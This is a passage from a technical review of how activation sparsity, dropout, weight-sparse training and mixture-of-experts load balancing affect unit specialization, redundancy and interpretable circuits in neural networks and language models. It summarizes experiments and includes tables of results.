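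Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 units per model, without knowing which model a unit came from. They counted a unit as interpretable if one concept explained at least 80 percent of its strongest responses. In modified models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of units were interpretable, compared with about 35 percent in ordinary models. In a modified 64-layer model with about 50 billion parameters, the share was 42 percent, compared with 33 percent in the ordinary model. That difference is about five units out of 60, which could easily be chance.

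The normalization step probably restored some of the superposition that the activation function had suppressed, since it can enlarge weak, spread-out activity. For example, one unit responded strongly to "left" and "right", but after normalization its weak responses included many more unrelated words. Elhage and colleagues took this as a sign that other features were hidden in small activations, where they might be harder to find than in an ordinary model. They later also became more pessimistic about their measure, because a unit can respond to one concept when strongly active and to several when weakly active.

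### A critical level or a gradual trend

None of these studies identifies a critical level of activity at which units or groups begin to specialize. Two of them report gradual trends in indirect measures of specialization. Bricken and colleagues found that forgetting decreased as k fell, and Aljundi and colleagues found that tasks used fewer important weights as inhibition grew, until accuracy suffered.

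In the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues, the way a feature is stored changed less abruptly as experts were added, even with only one expert active at a time. When features were absent on roughly 50 to 70 percent of inputs, training often produced quite different solutions with similar loss, which would make any threshold less sharp.

Sandbrink and colleagues found two distinct regimes, but these differed in how fast the gates adapted and which constraints applied to them. Rossigneux and Haroun compared networks with no competition to networks with one active group out of 4, 8 or 16. The large jump in mutual information comes between no competition and one active group out of four, and they did not test two or three active groups. They also added the entropy terms along with the limit on activity, so the jump cannot be attributed to the limit alone.

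## Dropout as a pressure towards redundancy

*Dropout* silences units at random, whereas top-k selection and competition silence them according to how they respond to the input. At every training step, each unit in a layer outputs zero with probability q, the drop rate. After training, all the units stay on. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) presented the method as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. With q = 0.5, about half the layer is silent at any step, but dropout can't steer different inputs to different units because the choice of which units to silence doesn't depend on the input.

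### Why copies lower the loss

Consider an output that adds up contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, where each contribution is a unit's activity multiplied by its weight. To keep the average output unchanged, training multiplies the surviving contributions by 1/(1 − q). A contribution is then 0 with probability q and c/(1 − q) otherwise, so its mean is still c and its variance is c² · q/(1 − q). Units drop out independently, so the variances add up, and the expected squared error is

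(target − Σ cᵢ)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ cᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is the loss that dropout adds. Suppose the target is 1 and a single unit contributes 1. At q = 0.5 the factor q/(1 − q) is 1, so the added loss is 1. The output is always 0 or 2, so it is off by 1 every time. If four identical units contribute ¼ each, the added loss falls to 4 × (¼)² = ¼. All four are dropped at once on an average of one step in 16 (0.5⁴), compared with one step in two for the single unit.

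Copies of a feature take up units that could have carried other features. If each unit is dropped with probability q and the weights are optimal, n copies of a feature reduce the error from omitting it to a fraction q / (q + n(1 − q)) of its original size. At q = 0.5, this fraction is a half with one copy, a quarter with three and a fifth with four. Suppose a layer has four units, each carrying one of two unrelated features, and three already carry the stronger one. Using the fourth unit for another copy of the strong feature, instead of the only copy of the weak one, lowers the loss if omitting the weak feature would cause less than a tenth as much error as omitting the strong one. At q = 0.1 that threshold is only about 1 percent, so heavy dropout can cause a narrow layer to lose weaker features that it would keep under light dropout.

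Redundancy also does not require identical copies. If activity can be negative, four units can carry two equally strong features by assigning two units to each feature or by giving every unit a different mixture of both. For suitable mixtures, dropout adds the same loss in both cases.

If activity cannot be negative, each unit's constant offset also counts towards the loss that dropout adds. In the earlier example of two uniform variables, this added loss equals the squared energy penalty when q = 0.5, so separate units again do better than mixed ones unless a nonlinear code avoids the offset. Dropout can therefore discourage mixing in this special case, although it generally encourages duplication.

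### Useful alone, but not the only holder

Dropout favors units whose output helps whichever other units are active. Srivastava and colleagues wrote that it keeps units from "co-adapting too much", which sounds like an argument for specialization. Units are co-adapted if they give a sensible result only in combination, for example when one contributes 3 and another contributes −2 to correct it. At q = 0.5, the added loss for this pair is 9 + 4 = 13. Two units that contribute ½ each give the same sum with an added loss of only ½.

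However, a unit that is useful alone need not be the only one doing its subtask. Four units in the two-digit network could all detect whether the first digit is odd, and each would be useful without the other three. In the co-adapted pair, by contrast, each unit is the only one doing its part of the sum, and neither is much use alone. The two claims about dropout are compatible because the same sum of squares penalizes both dependence on particular partners and concentration of a subtask in one unit.

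Probing or correlation analysis would still show that each of the four detectors responds to one property of one digit, but ablating them one at a time would not.

### How much damage the networks survive

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, argued that a network needs only enough redundant copies to withstand its own drop rate, so its protection against losing units should run out soon after that point. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits at drop rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels and others learned random labels, which a network can only memorize. They then silenced a growing share of the units and recorded accuracy on the training examples.

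All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of silenced units reached the drop rate used in training. Beyond that point, accuracy soon fell in the networks that had memorized random labels. Networks trained on true labels lost less accuracy, and were about equally robust at all three drop rates. The argument about a minimum number of copies fits the memorizing networks, but something else must explain most of the robustness of the networks trained on true labels. Perhaps recognizing real digits takes up less of their capacity.

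Morcos and colleagues also tested batch normalization, a common training method that rescales each unit's activity to a standard size. It made image classifiers more robust to ablation and reduced the number of units that responded mainly to one class. Ordinary training methods can therefore produce redundant, less selective units without silencing any units during training.

Redundancy also makes ablation evidence harder to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes conflicting results on whether class-selective units matter. In one earlier study, ablating units one at a time suggested that selectivity did not help, while ablating many together suggested that it did. Redundant units would produce this pattern, because removing one has little effect while its copies remain.

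### More clusters in the wiring

Dropout made the clusters in the wiring more distinct in the fully connected image classifiers of Filan and colleagues, although one might expect it to blur them if it spreads each job over many units. Each row of the table gives averages over ten pruned networks, each divided into four clusters. A lower n-cut means better-separated clusters. The photograph results come from *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study. The drop rate was 0.2 for photographs and 0.5 for the other data.

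| Images | Dropout | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 98.4% |
| Digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 | 97.9% |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 | 89.3% |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 | 86.9% |
| Photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 41.5% |
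| Photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 | 42.2% |

The effect is consistent but modest. Even with dropout, 43 to 46 percent of the connection weight runs between clusters. The effect also seems to require learning, since networks trained on random images they could not learn were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, with or without dropout. Results for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, were less consistent. Versions of the image classifier VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled versions only if training included both dropout and pruning.

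*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* does not establish the cause. The clusters may partly be groups of units that duplicate one another. Hod and colleagues point out that redundant units have similar weights and activity, so a clustering algorithm will tend to put them in the same cluster. Such a cluster could look important and coherent without performing a separate, complex subtask.

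To check this, they compared image classifiers trained with dropout and a penalty on squared weights (L2 regularization) with classifiers trained without either. The unregularized networks should contain fewer copies, yet their clusters scored higher on several measures. Hod and colleagues conclude that redundancy is not the only source of their results. The comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout, because the L2 penalty changed too. The paper also reports almost identical numbers for the unregularized networks in two quite different tests, probably because of a copying error. For both reasons, the comparison is weak evidence.

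### Fewer features, but not purer units

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats dropout as noise on a communication channel. A code without redundancy loses a fraction q of its information at every layer with dropout, so (1 − q)^N remains after N layers. An error-correcting code can keep about 1 − q through all N layers. With q = 0.2 and five layers, the code without redundancy keeps 33 percent of its information, while the error-correcting code can keep about 80 percent. Error correction spreads each input over many units, and Marshall and Kirchner argue that this works against monosemantic units.

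The experiment measured redundancy rather than the responses of single units. It used networks trained to reproduce photographs and ranked directions of activity by how much the activity varied along each one. With more dropout, the variation generally fell off faster down the ranking, so fewer directions accounted for most of it. This indicates redundancy, but groups of identical monosemantic units would produce the same pattern.

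Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Their count is e^H, where H is the entropy of the entries' shares of total activity. Ten equally active entries count as ten features, but the count falls towards one as a single entry comes to dominate.

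Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units to report whether certain groups of four bits contained an odd number of ones. Raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 cut the number of features by up to half, and the narrowest networks lost the most. They call the analysis exploratory and suggest that redundant copies use up capacity and push out less important features, as in the four-unit example above. Accuracy also fell, so some features may be missing because the networks learned the tasks less well.

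Dropout can therefore reduce superposition, which depends on how many features a layer stores, while making individual units more polysemantic. Units can become polysemantic even when a model has at least as many units as features, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues that Shi and colleagues describe. Random starting weights can assign several features to the same unit, and noise or a sparsity penalty during training can preserve that arrangement.

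Toy models also suggest that the drop rate matters. *Superposition and Dropout* reports that dropout generally inhibits superposition, except when features differ in importance. *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output* finds that dropout can make features line up with individual units, but that its effect falls into at least three regimes depending on the rate.

### Language models mostly train without it

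Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) note in *STLM Engineering Report* that GPT-2 used a dropout rate of 0.1, while Llama 2 and most other modern large language models omit dropout. Developers usually have enough text to train on each passage only once, which leaves little overfitting to prevent.

Hillier and colleagues tested dropout on limited and plentiful text in models with about 50 million parameters. When the model saw a small dataset repeatedly, a constant drop rate of 0.1 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 2.26 to 1.88. On plentiful text, the same rate raised perplexity from 2.29 to 2.34. Dropout could therefore become useful again for developers who run short of text and repeat it.

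In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested the single-pass case with BERT, which fills in missing words, and with Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. Models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35 percent of training was also worse than not using it at all. Hillier and colleagues likewise found that stopping dropout abruptly early in training hurt, although lowering the rate gradually brought a slight gain, to 2.26.

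Liu, Bauer and Manning also tested how easily they could edit facts in BERT. They shuffled the answers within each kind of fact, trained the model to give the new ones, and tested it on rephrased prompts. With MEND, a method that converts training gradients into targeted weight changes, edits succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout, given enough training. With ReFT, which changes the model's activity instead of its weights, success rates did not differ significantly.

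Their explanation is that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change more places. They did not check whether the model stored such copies. The model without dropout was also better in general, which might have made it easier to edit for other reasons.

Whether a model was trained with dropout matters when interpreting older studies of redundancy. Golechha and colleagues found that clusters in GPT-2 small often seemed able to substitute for one another, and dropout during GPT-2's training may have contributed to this. Dropout cannot explain similar compensation in models trained without it.

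### Dropping whole modules

When dropout silences whole modules, copies of a unit offer protection only if they are in different modules. Suppose four units contribute ¼ each and q = 0.5. If all four belong to one module, they fall silent together, and the added loss is 1, the same as if a single unit made the whole contribution. If they belong to four modules that drop out independently, the added loss is ¼. Dropping modules therefore favors copies in different modules, which makes the modules less dependent on each other but also more alike.

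In the two-digit network with shared inputs, each module would do best by learning to recognize both digits, because dropout often removes its partner. Either module could then work without the other, and neither would be specialized.

Layer dropping, a method related to dropout, skips whole layers at random during training. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested it as a way to train the language model BERT more efficiently and found that it prevents overfitting when a model passes over its data many times. Its effect on accuracy is therefore similar to that of ordinary dropout, but the experiment did not check whether the layers could work independently.

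For modules to be both independent and different, each has to be inactive mainly on inputs that belong to another module. Competition or a router can produce this pattern because it makes whether a module is active depend on the input, which random dropping cannot do.

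## Language models trained with few connections per neuron

Dropout silences parts of a network for one training step at a time, but a designer can also remove most of the connections permanently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with language models at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They reasoned that spreading a concept over several units would use more of the limited connections. A neuron that needs the concept uses one connection if it occupies a single unit, but ten if it is spread over ten units.

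### Training and pruning

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is called a residual channel. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, whose neurons process each token separately.

After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. Training starts with all weights available, and the share of nonzero weights then falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models end with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. The procedure also keeps only the largest quarter of activations at each point where a layer reads, computes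 or writes, so these models combine severe weight sparsity with mild activation sparsity.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive, and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, the correct answer depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

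For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. They trained the switches to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on, and held each switched-off node at its average activity over the training text. The circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

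Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuits are sufficient by construction, since they reach the target performance with the rest of the model held constant. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuits, and performance on the task collapsed.

Counting edges somewhat favors sparse models. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but may have only a few in a sparse one, even if both circuits contain the same 20 nodes. The factor of 16 therefore doesn't by itself show that fewer units take part in each task.

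### How a sparse model closes a string

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. One detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other identifies the type, with a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes.

An attention head in a later layer completes the task. Attention compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and copies a *value* from the tokens that match. The detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value, so the head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. This raises the probability of the matching closing quote. The query is almost constant. Replacing it with a fixed number throughout the training text raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it did.

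A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list as flat or nested. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens and treats a high average as nesting. If this description is right, a long enough nested list should lower the average until the circuit treats the list as flat. The complete, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the description than a good score on the task used to find the circuit.

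### A smooth exchange, so far

Gao and colleagues plotted circuit size against pretraining loss for models of different widths and sparsity levels. With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero gave smaller circuits but higher loss. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant reduced both circuit size and loss.

If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, doubling the width spreads them over twice as many neurons, each with half as many connections. It also roughly quadruples the number of possible weights, which gives training more freedom in where to place the nonzero ones. This fits the toy models of superposition, in which features shared units when units were scarce, and widening the model makes units less scarce.

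The curves show no critical level of sparsity at which circuits suddenly shrink, though they are averages over 20 tasks and could hide abrupt changes in individual ones. Moderate activation sparsity improved the trade-off, while higher levels worsened it. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally produced larger circuits.

A model with few active neurons instead of few connections gives a similar picture. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories. They varied the width of the MLP layers and the number of neurons, K, that could be active for each token. With M as the width in multiples of 256 neurons, the loss approximately followed

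loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Under this formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The loss has no threshold, but specialization might, because the interpretability comparison includes only one sparse model, which is too few to rule one out.

That model had 8 of 8,192 neurons active in each layer. To score a neuron, a language model described the text that activated the neuron most, then used the description to judge which new passages would activate it. The judgments were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score was 61 percent for a dense model that reached the same loss with an eighth as many neurons per layer, and 67 percent for a dense model of the same width. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting activity rather than from the extra width.

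### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because current processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Many neurons also stop activating during training and contribute nothing. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, although less so than in dense models. Keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to reach the abilities of the best dense ones.

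OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways forward: more efficient training methods, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction with *bridges*. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a pair of learned maps before each attention and MLP layer. One map translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and the other translates it back. Training also included hybrid runs that started in one model and finished in the other, and it penalized differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

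A change to one understandable channel in the sparse model can then be translated into a change in the dense model's activity. In a pair of four-layer models, Gao and colleagues altered the channel for quote type as if a double-quoted string had been single-quoted. The translated change sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. A similar test with a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the dense model carries the same information in a usable form, but not that it computes the information with the same few connections.

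### Does pruning find what the model really does?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Drori, a researcher in an Anthropic fellowship program, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

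Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to continue a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". Pruning can therefore build a working circuit for a behavior that the model presumably never learned. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

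Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun using the wrong name. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun 81 percent of the time. Many of the pruned circuits almost always got these sentences wrong, so they could not have been the method the full model used.

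These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against weight-sparse training. Drori also set discarded nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages, and later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, tested whether the circuits were necessary for the task, and manually checked the ones they describe in detail. They acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the discarded nodes take values from other training text. A reply to Drori's post proposes letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit cannot pass because the ablations cancel out by chance.

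### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from a single weight, whereas pruning starts from a task the researcher has chosen. To learn on which inputs the weight matters, they set it to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places. Each description was a short computer program, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

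To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. With a good description, this should recover at least 75 percent of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely. They also tested keeping the weight only where the description did not apply, which should recover no more than 25 percent. They excluded descriptions that applied to more than half of all positions. The last column of the table gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions reliably met these criteria on ten further samples of text.

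| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because the other two were trained on very different text. Of the two story-trained models, the sparse one had a rate about six times that of the dense one. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking.

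Even in the best case, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some may have a clear role that the method cannot express, because its programs mostly check the current token or its neighbors and would miss a condition such as "inside an open string". Among weights with a large effect in the sparse models, roughly one in four had a reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

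### Attempts at larger scale

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 small, with 26.8 million nonzero weights. About one in three of its weights was nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest earlier models. They also left out the limit on activations.

They tested its circuits on four language tasks. On two of them, ablating the circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. Other parts of the model may have been able to do the same job, or the model may have performed too poorly on those tasks for ablation to make much difference. The result doesn't separate the effects of scale and milder sparsity.

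Yan and colleagues start from a trained dense model and approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. This creates a new set of units between the two matrices, each with few input and output connections. After replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and adjusting the remaining weights, they reached a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the model trained sparse from the start. The conversion used less than 1 percent as much text as training that sparse model, not counting GPT-2's original training text. The converted model's circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks. Yan and colleagues also converted one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

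Conversion does not make the original neurons specialize, and Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that each new unit is monosemantic or independent. Barez and colleagues describe another option that takes little compute, which is to fine-tune a finished model until each attention head attends to only a few tokens. This keeps performance close to the original model's. Their November 2026 survey still lists scaling weight-sparse training beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an unsolved problem.

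### Small circuits and specialized units

The units in a small circuit need not be specialized. If the same ten neurons carry out both quote matching and bracket counting, each behavior has a small circuit, but none of the neurons is specialized. Conversely, 50 neurons that only detect quotation marks are specialized, even though together they make a large circuit.

Ordinary dense models can also have small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions of a dense model's computation in terms of its neurons are about as sparse as descriptions in terms of features learned by sparse autoencoders.

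Weight sparsity limits how many other features each feature interacts with, according to the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. A neuron with four input connections could still respond to four unrelated words, although having so few connections makes it easier to understand.

The string-closing circuit comes closest to showing both properties. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues checked its nodes on the whole range of training text and found that some, but not all, were monosemantic. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so they could contribute to many more other computations.

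Ablating a circuit and measuring only the damage to its own task doesn't show that the circuit is specialized, because ablating a unit that serves every task would also damage that task. Barez and colleagues define *specificity* as the effect of an ablation on the target behavior divided by its total effect on that behavior and a set of others. Applied to the 20 Python tasks, this measure would show whether an ablation can impair quote matching without impairing the other 19.

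Whether a neuron is specialized also depends on how finely one divides the subtasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in the Python model that responds mainly to numbers. Some of its nine nonzero input weights are described as mattering for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. The neuron is specialized if the subtask is detecting numbers, but it combines several subtasks if numbers of different lengths count separately.

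## Load balancing and specialization in mixture-of-experts training

Weight sparsity limits which connections exist, while a mixture-of-experts layer limits which blocks of neurons run for each token. Its router has one learned vector rᵢ for each expert and scores expert i by how well that vector matches the token's representation x:

sᵢ(x) = exp(rᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ · x)

The scores are positive and add up to 1. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and outputs

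Σ sᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum covers only those k experts.

### Collapse without balancing

These formulas don't require the router to use all the experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), an early large-scale test of the design, found that the router tended to settle on the same few experts, through the feedback that also leads units selected early to keep being selected under top-k selection.

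*Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao et al., 2025) traces this feedback to the training update for rᵢ. Each token that expert i processes changes rᵢ in proportion to both the expert's score for that token and how much more the expert helps than the average active expert.

When routing collapses onto a few experts, the rest are largely wasted. Shazeer and colleagues trained language models with 256 experts, 4 of them active per input. Without balancing, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load, and test perplexity was 39.8, about the same as the 39.7 of a balanced model with only 32 experts. With each of five balancing settings, the 256-expert model's perplexity was 35.6 or 35.7.

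The other reason for balancing is hardware. Developers spread the experts of a large model over many processors, and a layer can't finish until the processor with the busiest expert does. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained models that ran 8 of 64 experts per token, so an evenly used expert would process 12.5 percent of tokens. In one unbalanced model, the busiest expert in a layer processed about 89 percent of tokens on average.

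But unused experts do not always hurt accuracy. In the same experiments, the unbalanced models left 16 to 24 percent of their experts almost idle, yet their perplexity was within about 0.02 of the balanced models'. These models trained on only about a billion tokens and ended their training on computer code alone, so they may not have needed the extra experts.

### The standard balancing loss

Most developers add a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven use:

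N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average score of expert i over the same tokens. The table shows the loss for a layer with four experts that runs one expert per token.

| Routing | Shares of tokens (f) | Average scores (P) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 |
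| Lopsided | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.72 |
| Collapsed | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00 |

The shares are counts, which have no gradient, so training can lower the balancing loss only through the scores. In the lopsided case, moving 0.01 of average score from the first expert to the second lowers the loss by 4 · 0.01 · (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.024. The larger an expert's share, the more strongly the loss pushes its scores down. The developer multiplies the balancing loss by a small weight to keep it from overwhelming the task loss.

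### Even over which tokens?

An expert that specializes in code should receive many tokens from a program and few from a legal contract. Whether load balancing prevents this depends on which tokens are counted when computing each expert's share.

Suppose a batch contains a passage of code and an equally long passage of legal text. The router confidently splits the code evenly between experts 1 and 2, and the legal text evenly between experts 3 and 4. Over the code passage alone, the experts' shares and average scores are both ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the loss is 4 · (¼ + ¼) = 2. The legal passage also gives 2. Over both passages together, every expert's share and average score are ¼, so the loss is 1, the same as for perfectly even routing.

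The same routing is therefore penalized only if the developer balances each passage separately instead of balancing them together. To bring the loss down to 1 within each passage, the router would have to send a quarter of the code to each of the four experts, so all of them would have to learn code. They could still divide up things that occur in every passage, such as punctuation and verbs.

Perfect balance and distinct experts can therefore coexist. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also shows, using formal constructions, that losses that push experts apart are compatible with the standard balancing loss. Such constructions show that a solution exists, but training may not find it.

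Load balancing and specialization are harder to combine when subjects make up unequal shares of the data. If code made up 10 percent of the batch, two experts reserved for code would each receive 5 percent of the tokens. Balancing over the whole batch would then push other text to them as well.

### A few sequences or the whole batch

Large-scale training splits each batch across many processors, each working on a *micro-batch* that often contains only a few sequences. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that common training software computes the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and averages the results. Since developers often fill a micro-batch with text from one domain, computing the loss this way is close to balancing each passage separately.

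They fix this by adding up the expert counts from all processors before computing the shares. This requires little communication, because each processor sends only one number per expert. If the processors can't hold the whole batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts over several rounds.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two approaches in language models of three sizes. GSM8K is a set of math word problems for schoolchildren.

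| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 13.6 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 15.3 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 48.1 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 42.1 |
| 43 billion | 128, plus buffer | 5.779 | 46.3 |

The perplexity results are more reliable than the math scores. When the smallest model trained for longer, its perplexity was slightly better with 512 sequences balanced together than with 128, but its GSM8K score was lower (25.4 versus 28.8). Differences of a few points in the math scores may therefore be due to chance.

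Qiu and colleagues also recorded how often the router chose each expert on text from different domains. With micro-batch balancing, the router chose all experts about equally often on English literature, and no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or math. With global balancing, many experts' frequencies exceeded 0.20 on math. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were also among the most used for code. General English text had fewer heavily used experts.

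This is evidence about routing, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate specialization more rigorously. An ablation would show whether removing the experts most often selected for math hurts the model's performance on math.

### Is it the variety of text or the number of tokens?

A global batch contains more tokens than a micro-batch, and more varied ones. More tokens give a less noisy estimate of each expert's share, which might improve training regardless of specialization. To separate the effect of token count from that of variety, Qiu and colleagues computed the shares from a random sample of the global batch that had as many tokens as a micro-batch. They ran this control, called *shuffle*, on the 3.4-billion-parameter model.

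| Shares computed from | Perplexity, shorter training | Perplexity, longer training |
|---|---|---|
| One micro-batch | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| Random sample of the same size | 8.041 | 7.214 |
| Global batch | 8.038 | 7.198 |

The random sample gave 98 percent of the improvement in the shorter runs and 91 percent in the longer ones. This rules out the number of tokens as the main cause, so the remaining explanation is the variety of text. The result does not prove that specialization produced the improvement, because Qiu and colleagues do not report how specialized the experts became in the shuffled runs.

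Weakening the penalty helped less than balancing over more sequences. Cutting the weight of the micro-batch loss to an eighth of its usual value lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159. Adding computation by running six experts per token instead of four also improved the model less than balancing over eight sequences instead of two.

The timing also mattered. In runs of 100,000 steps, switching from two sequences to 512 after 10,000 steps gave a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for 512 throughout and 7.383 for two throughout. The switch recovered just over half of the improvement, even though 90% of the training came after it. Routers seem to fix many of their choices early, as the winner-take-all networks of Srivastava, Masci and colleagues did.

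Global balancing slows training because a processor's tokens may go mostly to a few experts even when the whole batch is balanced. Each training step took 5.8 percent longer for the 43-billion-parameter model. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1 percent of the global weight cut the slowdown to 2.6 percent and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### A test with known subjects

In ordinary training text, nobody knows which expert should handle which token. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) created a setting where the right assignment is fairly clear. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with mostly different scripts, including German, Thai and Arabic. The models had one mixture-of-experts layer and used 4 of its 32 experts for each token, so each language could have four experts to itself.

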